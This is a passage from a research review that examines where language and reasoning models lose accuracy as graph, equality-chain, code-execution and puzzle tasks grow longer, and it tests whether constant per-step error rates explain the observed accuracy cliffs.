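When the team listed the edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect. With an ordered list, the next edge is always the next item, so the model can copy from top to bottom. With a scrambled list, it must search hundreds of edges at every step for the one that begins at the current node. The answer is equally long in both cases, so length alone does not explain the failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that the reasoning models rarely hit their length limits, and they conclude that the models lack reasoning ability rather than tokens. The ordering result supports a narrower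 conclusion, that much of the difficulty on chains lies in looking up edges.

Their reading of R1's chains of thought supports the same conclusion. They examined 20 cases in which R1 wrongly answered that no path existed and 20 in which it gave a wrong path, all with a lookahead of at least 300. One case could contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | "No path" answers (of 20) | Wrong paths (of 20) |
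|---|---|---|
| Skipped a needed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Missed one of the edges at the start node | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

In one trace, R1 looked for edges leaving node 860, considered one and wrongly dismissed it as "not listed". After such a mistake, it usually searched the wrong branch correctly, and its conclusion followed from the edges it had kept. In 11 of the wrong paths, R1 had both skipped a real edge and invented another. These graphs are all well past the collapse threshold, so the traces show how R1 fails on very long searches. Its first failures near the threshold may look different.

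### How much real material lies beyond the thresholds

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured how often such depths occur in large real-world graphs, including knowledge graphs and citation networks. In one large knowledge graph and in a pool of 24 other datasets, the 99th percentile of lookahead between pairs of nodes is 100, so only about one pair in a hundred is beyond the point where path finding starts to collapse.

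In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the team used the number of lines as a stand-in for lookahead. The median proof has 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, so about half the proofs are at or beyond the start of the collapse range for proof planning, and about a quarter are beyond its end. The team's claim that most real-world examples fall within the models' range holds for the graphs but is doubtful for the proofs.

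Both comparisons are rough. People don't ask about random pairs of nodes, and the number of lines in a proof is a weak measure of search because many lines follow obviously from the one before. In a more direct test, the team changed one detail in a randomly chosen line of a real proof, such as a quantifier or the direction of an inequality, and asked the models to find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped abruptly on the longer proofs. The models also reported errors in unaltered proofs, partly because the collection is noisy, which may also explain some of the failures on altered proofs.

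### Chains of equalities

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem further by giving models a random list of equalities between variables and asking whether two of the variables were equal. For example, if a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, then a1 = a3. The depth of a problem is the number of links, or hops, in the shortest chain of equalities connecting the two variables.

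With 144 variables and its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate jumped from about 4% on one-hop questions to 58% on two-hop questions and 85% on three-hop questions. R1 was wrong on only 0.04% of questions at three hops and 0.78% at seven.

At three hops, the plain model's error rate was 85%. Two variables joined by a chain are always equal, so the model answered "no" to 85% of questions whose answer was "yes". It seems to have accepted equalities that were stated directly and rejected most of the others. Zheng and colleagues describe the error rate as close to random, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong only half the time.

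That rule would also explain where the plain model's errors peak. It did worst when the equalities were just dense enough to join almost all the variables into one group, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the chaotic structure of the problem. At that density, with 144 variables, each variable appears in about five equalities, so only about 3.5% of pairs have a direct one. A model that accepted only direct equalities would be wrong on roughly 95% of pairs, and the measured peak was above 90%. R1's errors peaked in sparser lists, with about one equality per variable, where the chains are longest.

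The comparison is mostly between answering at once and writing a chain of thought. With its thinking mode on, the same DeepSeek-V3.2 had a peak error rate of about 1%, as did GPT-5-mini. R1's peak was 3.4%. Changing the prompt helped far less. Spelling out the rules of equality made no clear difference to the plain model, and worked examples helped little if at all. Rewording the question as one about connected parts of a graph did lower its error rate.

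R1's error rate did not jump abruptly in the range tested, but it roughly doubled with each hop between three and seven. If that continued, about a third of its answers would be wrong by twelve hops, though the depth results stop at seven. With 200 variables, its error rate rose above 10% at some densities, even when the team asked only one question per graph. Each of those rates is based on 100 questions, so an observed 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. R1 made errors more often when asked ten questions in a row about the same graph.

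### Citation searches with 2026 models

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies, using real citations between scientific papers published from April 2026 on. A typical prompt holds up to 200,000 tokens and mixes the papers and their reference lists with unrelated material such as computer code or essays. The model must find which papers it can reach from a given paper by following citations in either direction.

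The papers in each problem form separate groups, called components, with no citations between them. Some questions ask whether a second paper is reachable from the first, some ask which of four candidates is reachable, and some ask how many papers are reachable. The problems vary in difficulty by the number of papers in a component and by the question depth, which is the number of papers on the path from the first paper to the second. Wrong paths lead away from both ends, so a solver has to search.

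As components grew from 100 papers to 250, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol and three Gemini models fell from 69–88% to 43–67%. The decline was gradual, and part of it comes from the mix of questions. Counting questions, by far the hardest type, rose from 29 of the 100 problems at the smallest size to 40 of the 100 at the largest. If the three types of question counted equally at every size, each model's drop would be four to seven points smaller. Sol's starting accuracy is uncertain because it has only 27 results at the smallest size.

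Most of the remaining drop comes from the counting questions. As components grew, Gemini 3.8 Flash did not get worse at the other two types, but its accuracy on counting fell from 79% to 55%, 50% and 25%, a steep decline with no single break. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, and all three Qwen3.5 models answered no counting questions correctly at any size. Luna's typical count was about 30% of the true number, which suggests that it stopped long before finding every paper.

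Increasing question depth causes sharper falls in accuracy. A yes-or-no question requires a model to find the path only when the two papers are connected, which makes the correct answer "yes". The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | 4 papers on the path | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest) | 88 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
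| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 79 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 93 | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Luna and Sol both drop sharply in accuracy, at depths one doubling apart, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro decline more gradually. Each percentage is based on only 14 to 21 questions, but Sol's fall from 13 correct out of 14 to 3 out of 20 is too large to be chance. Depth doubles from one column to the next, so the table can't show whether Sol fails suddenly at, say, 11 papers or declines steadily between 8 and 16.

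At the two largest depths, Luna, Sol and the Qwen models answered "no" to almost everything, which earns about 50% when half the correct answers are "no". Gemini 3.8 Flash had the opposite bias. At a depth of 32 it still answered "yes" to every connected pair but was right on only 36% of the unconnected ones, so its perfect score in the last column doesn't prove that it found the paths.

Tran and Saparov tested the effect of offering a negative answer by adding a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, stating that none of the papers was reachable. This option was always wrong. Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% and the smallest Qwen model's from 72% to 15%, both below the 20% expected from random guessing. Both models also wrote much less, and Luna's reasoning tokens dropped by more than half. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

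All the main runs used low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers. In a separate test, high effort raised Luna from 38% to 48% but did not reliably help Gemini 3.8 Flash or the smallest Qwen model. That test did not include Sol, so Sol's sharp drop between 8 and 16 papers may come at a larger number of papers with higher effort.

### When an average hides the cliffs

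Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, tested nine standard graph problems on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes, with 50 graphs for each problem and size band. They gave most models eight attempts at each graph and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, Qwen3-32B scored as follows, averaged over the nine problems:

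| Nodes | 8–15 | 16–30 | 31–50 | 51–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs solved (%) | 100 | 98 | 87 | about 72 | 59 | 47 |

This decline is gradual, with no drop larger than about 15 points between neighbouring bands. The scoring overstates the model's reliability, because only one of its eight attempts has to be correct. A model that is right 10% of the time would still pass 57% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues scored the most common of the eight answers instead, Qwen3-32B fell from 98% in the smallest band to 63% at 31–50 nodes and 27% at 81–120.

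The average also combines problems that fail at different sizes, so it can decline gradually even if accuracy on each problem drops abruptly. In the largest size band, Qwen3-32B still solved 60% of heaviest-triangle problems, which involve finding three connected nodes with the largest total weight. On the minimum spanning tree problem, which involves finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, its accuracy fell from 48% at 51–80 nodes to zero at 81–120. The figures for this second problem are not very stable, since the paper gives both 63% and 23% for the same model at 31–50 nodes, but the model clearly reached zero on it while still solving most triangle problems.

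*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same caution, since it averages results across 202 tasks and many models. When models wrote out their answers, accuracy was 67% on graphs of 10 nodes, 39% at 100, 20% at 1,000 and 10% at 10,000. It fell much less when they wrote programs that loaded the graph from a file. Each graph size is ten times the last, which is too wide a gap to show whether accuracy on any single task drops abruptly.

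Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the size of a graph from the length of its description. They kept graphs of 80 nodes and 200 edges the same but lengthened the node names, which increased the prompts from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. On the triangle problem, R1 fell from 100% to 22% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 68% to 10%. Part of the decline on larger graphs may therefore come from the extra text, and the same could be true of DeepRD, where a greater lookahead also means a longer prompt.

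Tran and Saparov found no such effect when they lengthened their prompts from 200,000 tokens to 922,000. Luna stayed at 38–44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could have been due to chance. But they added unrelated text, which a model can ignore. Longer node names make every edge harder to find and copy, which a model has to do at each step.

The errors in Zhang and colleagues' study fit this account. They had o3-mini label the mistakes in failed answers, and three postgraduates checked a sample of the labels. Choosing the wrong algorithm made up about 6% of Qwen3-32B's errors, both on search problems and on problems that call for a series of locally best choices. Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm made up 35% of errors on the search problems and 49% on the others, most often wrong updates to intermediate results and skipped nodes or edges. In both groups, the model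 misremembered the graph in more than a fifth of the errors.

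## Code tasks

In the graph studies, models usually picked a suitable algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out. Code lets experimenters test execution separately, because a finished program already specifies every step.

In output prediction, the model reads a short function and an input and states what the function returns. Many studies take their functions from CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. Other tasks ask the model to write a program from a description, fill a gap in an existing program or translate it into another language. Repair tasks give the model a real bug report and the project it concerns. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) notes that SWE-bench, a repair test, records whether the model solved the problem but gives little insight into why it failed. None of the studies below measures how repair changes as one difficulty parameter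 rises.

### Few lines, many steps

Researchers measure the difficulty of code by its number of lines or by its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code and grows with every branch and loop. They also count executed steps, the lines the computer runs for a particular input, counting a line each time it runs. Some studies chain functions together and count the functions.

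These numbers can be far apart, as this function shows:

```python
def f(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

It halves an even number, triples an odd one and adds one, and counts the rounds until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it runs as follows:

| Round | n before | Even? | n after | steps |
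|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | yes | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | no | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | yes | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | no | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | yes | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | yes | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | yes | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | yes | 1 | 8 |

Each round runs four lines, and the start, the last loop check and the return add three, so the computer executes 35 lines over eight rounds. Starting from 26 takes ten rounds and 43 lines, while starting from 27 takes 111 rounds and 447 lines. The code has nine lines and three independent paths in every case.

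A single line of code can also require a lot of work. A call that computes an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, takes one line, but working out the result by hand takes hundreds of operations.

### Executed steps, length and branches

In *CodeGlance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy on the CRUXEval functions against the number of executed steps, lines of code and independent paths. Accuracy dropped by more than 30% within the first 20 executed steps and kept falling after that. It held steady for functions of up to five lines, then declined more gradually, to about 27% at 12 lines or more. Accuracy barely changed between one and five independent paths. This makes sense because the computer follows only one branch at each decision, so a program with many branches can still have a short run.

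A 30% drop is steep for so few steps, but it is not a fall to near zero. The curves are also trend lines through hundreds of different functions, so they could hide a sharper drop in any one kind of program.

The models were GPT-4o and versions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, none of them a reasoning model. Adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the largest Qwen model's CRUXEval score from 65% to 78% and the smallest's from 22% to 46%. The 20-step figure is therefore weak evidence of where a reasoning model would start to fail.

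Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy unexpectedly rose and then fell as code called more functions with unfamiliar names, whose behavior the models had to guess. Accuracy was about 20% with one such function, peaked at roughly 55%, and fell to 35–40% with many. They suggest that several unknown functions give clues about one another. The set had only 50 programs, so the shape of this curve is uncertain.

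### Which lines run

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list exactly which lines of a program run for a given input. The programs, in order of increasing complexity, were 298 from CRUXEval, 100 from HumanEval and 47 from PythonSaga, which has more deeply nested code. The table gives the percentage of programs each model got exactly right on its first answer.

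| Model | CRUXEval | HumanEval | PythonSaga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92 | 83 | 60 |
| Grok-4 | 86 | 78 | 55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90 | 79 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 50 | 6 |

How steep the decline looks depends on the model as much as on the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score drops almost abruptly between the second and third sets, while Claude Sonnet 4's declines in steps of 9 and 23 points.

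Whether models fail on more complex programs also depends on the question. The team asked the models to change the input to each of the same programs so that it would reach a branch it had skipped. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94%, 84% and 92% across the three sets, and GPT-5 mini scored 81%, 77% and 83%. The more complex programs were barely harder for this task. Listing the lines that run is scored all-or-nothing and requires the model to follow the whole run, whereas reaching one branch may depend on only a few conditions.

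### Chaining functions together

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, made problems harder by feeding one program's output into the next. For output prediction, they paired functions so that the first one's output type matched the second one's input type. In one example, the first function returns "space" if a text is blank and "no" otherwise. The second shifts the letters a to d forward by one and counts each letter. A blank text gives "space", whose letters become s, p, b, d and e, so the answer is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

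They tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, on one, two and three linked programs. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Task | R1: one | two | three | QwQ: one | two | three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 94 | 79 | 79 | 83 | 75 | 72 |
| Filling a missing block | 69 | 17 | 16 | 49 | 13 | 9 |
| Translation, Java to C | 94 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 72 | 55 |
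| Translation, Python to C | 82 | 86 | 85 | 66 | 60 | 46 |
| Translation, Java to Fortran | 58 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 28 | 11 |

Performance drops abruptly only on the gap-filling task, at the second program for both models. QwQ's translations get steadily worse, while the quality of R1's barely changes except when translating into Fortran, which has less training material.

The sudden drop in gap filling is too large to be explained by the number of gaps alone. If R1 filled each of two gaps as reliably as it fills a single one, it would fill both correctly about 48% of the time, not 17%. With three gaps the figure would be about 34%, but R1 scores 16%, almost the same as with two. If the difficulty built up with each added program, the score would have kept falling.

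The output requirements also change between one program and two. For one program, the model must return the missing code as plain text, while for two it must return a JSON object with a separate entry for each program, and the programs must then run with the output of one passing into the other. A model could fail at this for reasons that have little to do with the length of the reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate these reasons from the effect of length.

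Chaining does not always add much difficulty either. In the example above, the first function can return only two words, so the pair has only two possible answers, whatever the text. This may partly explain why R1 predicts outputs as well for three functions as for two.

Fang and colleagues read through failed gap-filling attempts and found that the model often either passed the wrong value from one program to the next or got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. In the trace they print, the model counts the elements of a list one by one, starts over, and fixates on a doubtful detail of a loop. It then repeats that the code may be correct and the error elsewhere until the text ends.

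They also had the models retry wrong answers whose reasoning was unusually long or looked odd in some other way. On output prediction, R1 corrected 16 of 20 such answers for single functions, 11 of 51 for chains of two and 10 of 66 for chains of three. Many of the single-function failures were therefore slips that a second attempt could fix, but R1 tended to fail repeatedly on the same longer chains.

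### Whole repositories

Real software spreads its logic over many files. Li and colleagues built 2,492 questions from the automated tests of seven Python libraries. In each test, they hid the stated correct value of something, such as the length of a stored list. The model had to work out that value and could read any file in the library but not run code. To keep models from answering from memory, the team first changed the tests' inputs and ran the code to get the new answers.

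Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67% right, DeepSeek-V3.1 61% and GPT-5.2 57%. The team then measured three things about each question by tracing back from the hidden value to everything that affected it:

- the lines of code in the functions involved
- the number of steps that changed the program's state on the way to the value
- the number of separate inputs that together determine the value.

They describe a "cliff effect" beyond 600 relevant lines and a clear decline beyond 100 state-changing steps. With more than 20 separate inputs, every model except Claude fell below 40%.

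Despite these thresholds, accuracy correlates only weakly with the number of steps. The correlation lies between −0.12 and −0.16 across the five models, so a straight-line relationship accounts for less than 3% of the variation in right and wrong answers. A weak correlation doesn't rule out a sharp drop at one point, since most questions may lie on one side of it. But in real code, the numbers of lines, steps and separate inputs rise together. When the team held the other two measures constant, the number of inputs still had a clear link to failure, but the links for lines and steps were no longer statistically significant. The apparent sharp drop at 600 lines may therefore come largely from the inputs that longer code tends to combine.

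In one failed test, the model had to combine a graph with a length limit by listing all simple paths of at most two connections. It built the graph correctly and listed its paths, but ignored the limit and included paths with three and four connections.

The 100-step figure can't be compared with the 20 steps in CodeGlance, because Li and colleagues count only the steps that affect the answer and trace calls only three levels deep. Without the depth limit, their traces grew about sixfold.

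### Results that do not fit

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could predict the results of 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models were correct 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and type of input. The programs they got wrong were not longer or more complex than the ones they got right, which suggests that length and complexity did not cause the failures.

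Failed programs averaged 11.7 lines and solved ones 10.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. The failed programs had fewer independent paths, 2.8 on average against 4.1, and scored lower on a measure of difficulty based on the operators and variables in the code.

All of these measures describe the code as written, not the number of steps it executes. The study has indirect evidence on steps, because it ran each program on five ordinary inputs and five edge cases, such as extreme values, empty lists or very long strings. One edge case for a program that reads brackets was a string of 100 bracket pairs. Across the four models, 503 of 8,540 answers were wrong on ordinary inputs, compared with 921 of 8,540 on edge cases. The code was identical, so its length and branches can't explain the increase. Longer runs probably explain part of it, but an empty list can be tricky even though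 it makes the run shorter.

The models' mistakes also help explain why they can fail on simple code. Calculation errors were the most common. Gemini counted 100 list elements as 96, and Claude could not work out an MD5 hash. One hard calculation in a short program is enough to make the answer wrong. When Abdollahi and colleagues supplied the correct result of the failed calculation, the models fixed 58% of these wrong answers.

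In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) tested models on writing programs, using 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks that use common libraries. Fourteen tasks came from the benchmark's hard set and 86 from the rest, which they call the full set.

| Model | Full set (%) | Hard set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
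| o3-mini | 55.8 | 35.7 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.2 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The text gives o3-mini's drop as 21.3 points, which does not match the table. Xue and colleagues call Claude's result remarkably resilient, but its drop is smaller mainly because it did worse on the easier tasks. Claude solved three of the 14 hard tasks and R1 solved two, a difference of about seven points.

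Even the larger drops are far from an abrupt failure, and part of them comes from how BigCodeBench chose its hard tasks. Hard tasks had to use more than two libraries, have a longer than average solution and have a success rate below 50% among the models already tested. The last criterion selects tasks that models often failed, so lower scores on them are expected.

### Chain-reaction machines and newer models

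*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the newest code study, tests models from September 2026. The models write programs for Blender, a 3D graphics package, that build and animate chain-reaction machines. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over dominoes and tip a seesaw. The difficulty parameter is the number of stages, each of which must set off the next. In one task the model works from reference images of a machine with 4 to 13 stages. In another it receives a list of 4 to 12 parts and must arrange them itself.

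Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, viewed frames of the animation and scored each section from 0 to 10 for whether its parts moved properly and triggered the next stage. The result is the average of the section scores. Before this analysis, GPT-6 Astra fixed programs that crashed, without changing the intended machine, so the scores mostly reflect whether the machine works.

On the image task, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages, while GPT-6 Astra's declined more gradually, to about a fifth of its early level at 13 stages. On the parts task, GPT-6 Astra's score fell steeply between five and eight stages, to below 1 out of 10. The same model's score can therefore decline gradually on one task and abruptly on a closely related one.

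Both models did better inside a coding agent, a program that lets the model work through a task in several rounds. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex had the smallest decline and averaged 5.25 on the image task, against 2.47 without Codex. Its advantage may be partly due to the test's design, since GPT-6 Astra in Codex also assembled the reference machines.

These scores are averaged over stages, so a machine that works only up to its sixth stage still earns partial credit. That makes the sharp drops more notable than they would be under all-or-nothing scoring, but each drop is based on few machines. The published percentages are consistent with 100 machines in the image task and 63 in the parts task, or about ten or fewer for each number of stages.

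### How far code shows true cliffs

Very little of this evidence meets the definition of a performance cliff. R1's fall in gap filling is the most abrupt, but it starts from 69%, levels off at 16% and coincides with a change in the answer format. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to 6% on PythonSaga, but these programs come from a different collection and are also longer, more nested and more complex. The drops for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the best candidates because the number of stages is a real difficulty parameter, though adding a stage also makes the layout of the machine harder.

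It is hard to test for abrupt failure with ordinary code because longer functions tend to run more steps, hold more variables and call more libraries, so a curve for one parameter also reflects the others. Averaging over unrelated programs can also hide abrupt failures, as it did with the graph problems. The gradual curves for code therefore don't show that models fail gradually on any one kind of program.

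A better experiment would keep one program fixed and change only its input, for example from 26 to 27 in the function above. Even that pair would need care, because 27 is a famous starting value and a model may have memorized that it takes 111 rounds. Familiar code can raise scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 73% of the library questions right with the original tests, and 61% after Li and colleagues changed them.

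## Constant error rates and all-or-nothing scoring

The simplest proposed cause is that errors compound at a constant rate. This gives a formula that predicts where accuracy falls and how steeply.

### From one step to a whole solution

Suppose a solution has T steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability e. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, and the first two right with probability (1 − e)². For all T steps,

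$$\text{accuracy} = (1-e)^T.$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this value never exceeds $\exp(-eT)$, and for small $e$ the two are almost equal. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on $eT$, the average number of mistakes per attempt. It is about 37% when a solution is long enough to contain one mistake on average, and about 5% when it is long enough to contain three.

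*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to find how long a task can get before accuracy falls to a chosen level. Accuracy falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$ steps, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Lawsen applies the same formula to tokens. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has just under a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake, which is roughly the length of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution at about ten tokens per move.

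The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and that the model never repairs a mistake. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, but this matters less because, with all-or-nothing scoring, the first mistake already fails the answer and later ones don't lower the score. The formula is therefore not too optimistic for the reason Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, which is that an early mistake corrupts the steps after it.

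*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the more general version. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance of failing at step $t$, given no earlier failure. Accuracy is then the product of $1 - \lambda_t$ over all steps, and the simple formula holds if $\lambda_t$ is the same at every step.

### Smooth against moves, steep against disks

Take a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves, so that e = 0.001. On Tower of Hanoi the formula gives:

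| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

Accuracy decays smoothly with the number of moves, halving every 693 moves. When plotted against the number of disks, it stays high for a while and then drops from 77% to 13% as three disks are added.

The drop looks steep because each added disk roughly squares the accuracy. A nine-disk solution is two eight-disk solutions with one move between them, so a model that solves eight disks 77% of the time solves nine about 60% of the time. Squaring barely changes a number close to 100% but quickly shrinks a lower one.

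Even the collapse threshold depends on whether accuracy is plotted against the number of disks or the number of moves. Accuracy falls fastest between nine and ten disks, but when plotted against moves it falls fastest at the start, which puts the threshold at zero moves.

Accuracy on other puzzles would fall gradually at this error rate. In Checker Jumping, the number of moves grows only with the square of the number of checkers, so accuracy would be 89% with 10 checkers of each colour, 64% with 20 and 38% with 30.

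The squaring rule also limits how steep the Tower of Hanoi curve can be. One extra disk can lower the success rate by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%, and falling from 90% to 10% takes between four and five extra disks. A constant error rate therefore can't produce a fall from 95% to 15% when one disk is added.

The curve also has the same steep shape for every model. Halving the error rate moves it one disk to the right, and cutting the rate to a tenth moves it a little over three disks. A much more reliable model would therefore fail only a few disks later.

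### Abrupt falls and pattern matching

A constant error rate per step can cause abrupt collapse, which undermines Utsho and colleagues' inference that such collapse is a sign of pattern matching. In their own description of Tower of Hanoi, they write the success rate as $p^{2^n-1}$, where p is the chance that a step is correct and n is the number of disks, and they note that this leads to a sharp collapse.

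A program that ran the correct recursive algorithm on faulty hardware, garbling one move in a thousand, would have the accuracy shown in the table above. A model that had merely memorised move patterns and made mistakes at the same rate would produce an identical curve, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is using the algorithm.

A drop of more than 25 points per disk would be evidence against a constant error rate but not for pattern matching, since a model could also follow a genuine algorithm less reliably on larger puzzles. The pattern-matching hypothesis also predicts inconsistent intermediate states and poor transfer between puzzles. These are better tests of the hypothesis because the formula makes no predictions about either.

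The published accuracies don't show whether the error rate is constant. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on eight disks, which would require a constant error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate, the formula gives 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. A model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so a score of zero at nine disks is consistent with a constant error rate. The position of the first mistake is a better test of whether the rate is constant.

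### Where the first wrong move comes

If every move carries the same risk e of a mistake, the first wrong move comes after 1/e moves on average, however many disks there are. In a short puzzle, the average among failed attempts is lower, because the solution ends before later mistakes can happen. The average position of the first wrong move in failed attempts should therefore rise with puzzle size and then level off.

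Shojaee and colleagues report results that don't fit a constant error rate. The first wrong move came at around move 40 on eight disks (around move 50 according to another passage of the paper), around move 100 on ten disks, and before move 50 on twelve. Shorter puzzles leave less room for late mistakes, so the first mistake in failed attempts should come somewhat earlier, but this effect is too small to explain the rise from eight to ten disks. If the first mistake came at move 100 on average in a long puzzle, it would come at about move 78 in failed eight-disk attempts. The same effect would make the first mistake come later on twelve disks than on ten, but it came earlier.

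The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts each figure summarises. Individual attempts vary widely under a constant error rate. When the average first mistake comes at move 100, about 39% of attempts fail by move 50 and 37% get past move 100. In their appendix, Shojaee and colleagues write that models "sometimes" fail before move 50 on twelve disks, and a few such attempts would be unremarkable. But if the figure is an average of 25 attempts, the probability that it would fall below 50 by chance is roughly one in a thousand.

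The five-disk puzzle is a stronger test. An error rate that puts the first mistake at move 40 on average would give about a 46% chance of getting all 31 of its moves right, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time. The moves are no harder in the eight-disk puzzle, since the first 31 moves of its shortest solution are a five-disk solution that ends on the middle peg. One error rate for all sizes can't explain both results, so the risk per move must depend on the size of the puzzle or on what the model has written before.

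Shojaee and colleagues also found that reasoning models usually get further than plain ones before their first mistake, but with more variation, which they take as a sign of instability. A constant error rate would also produce this extra variation, because the standard deviation of the first mistake's position would be about equal to its average. A model that gets twice as far on average would therefore vary about twice as much.

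Rare slips can't explain the failures on short puzzles either. To score 5%, a model would have to get about 12% of moves wrong on the 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle and about 24% wrong on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. A model with error rates that high is having trouble with the moves themselves, and the number of moves matters less.

### Switching off random sampling

Random sampling of tokens is one possible cause of a constant error rate. Suppose the right token is always the most probable, but the software draws a less probable one about once in a thousand moves. Always choosing the most probable token (temperature zero) would then remove every mistake.

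When Shojaee and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed sooner on two puzzles, at eight disks instead of nine in Tower of Hanoi and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. Unlucky draws are therefore not the whole cause. At some point the model's most probable continuation is wrong, and a random draw sometimes avoids that error.

The result doesn't rule out a constant error rate, because the most probable move could be wrong at a small, fixed share of positions. It also can't show how steep the decline is. With no randomness, all 25 attempts at a puzzle size should give the same answer, so they amount to a single attempt and any decline looks like a vertical drop. If R1 has an 18% chance of solving eight disks, it would fail that attempt 82% of the time, so failing one size earlier is weak evidence.

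### Tests that isolate single steps

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked models for only the first c moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, varying c while keeping the number of disks at ten. They numbered the disks in random order to prevent memorised answers, and their prompt gave a rule for choosing which disk to move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still fell as c grew, so a longer answer is enough to cause failure even when the puzzle stays the same size. But a constant error rate per token fitted their data poorly.

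The assumption of a constant error rate fits much better when the model handles each move in a separate call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this setup on Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The error rate stayed nearly the same as they added disks. When they ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times, which suggests that most mistakes are random rather than tied to particular moves.

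On Checker Jumping, the error rate varies sharply between moves, even with a separate call for each move. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that o4-mini's error rate on Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. GPT-5.2 had similar spikes at 15 checkers of each colour. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty isn't inherent to the puzzle.

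A few hard moves can matter more than hundreds of easy ones. One move with a 50% error rate halves the accuracy of the whole solution, while a hundred moves at 0.1% each lower it by only about a tenth. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore gives key tokens and ordinary tokens separate error rates in the formula. If the number of key tokens stops growing, accuracy can level off even as the text gets longer.

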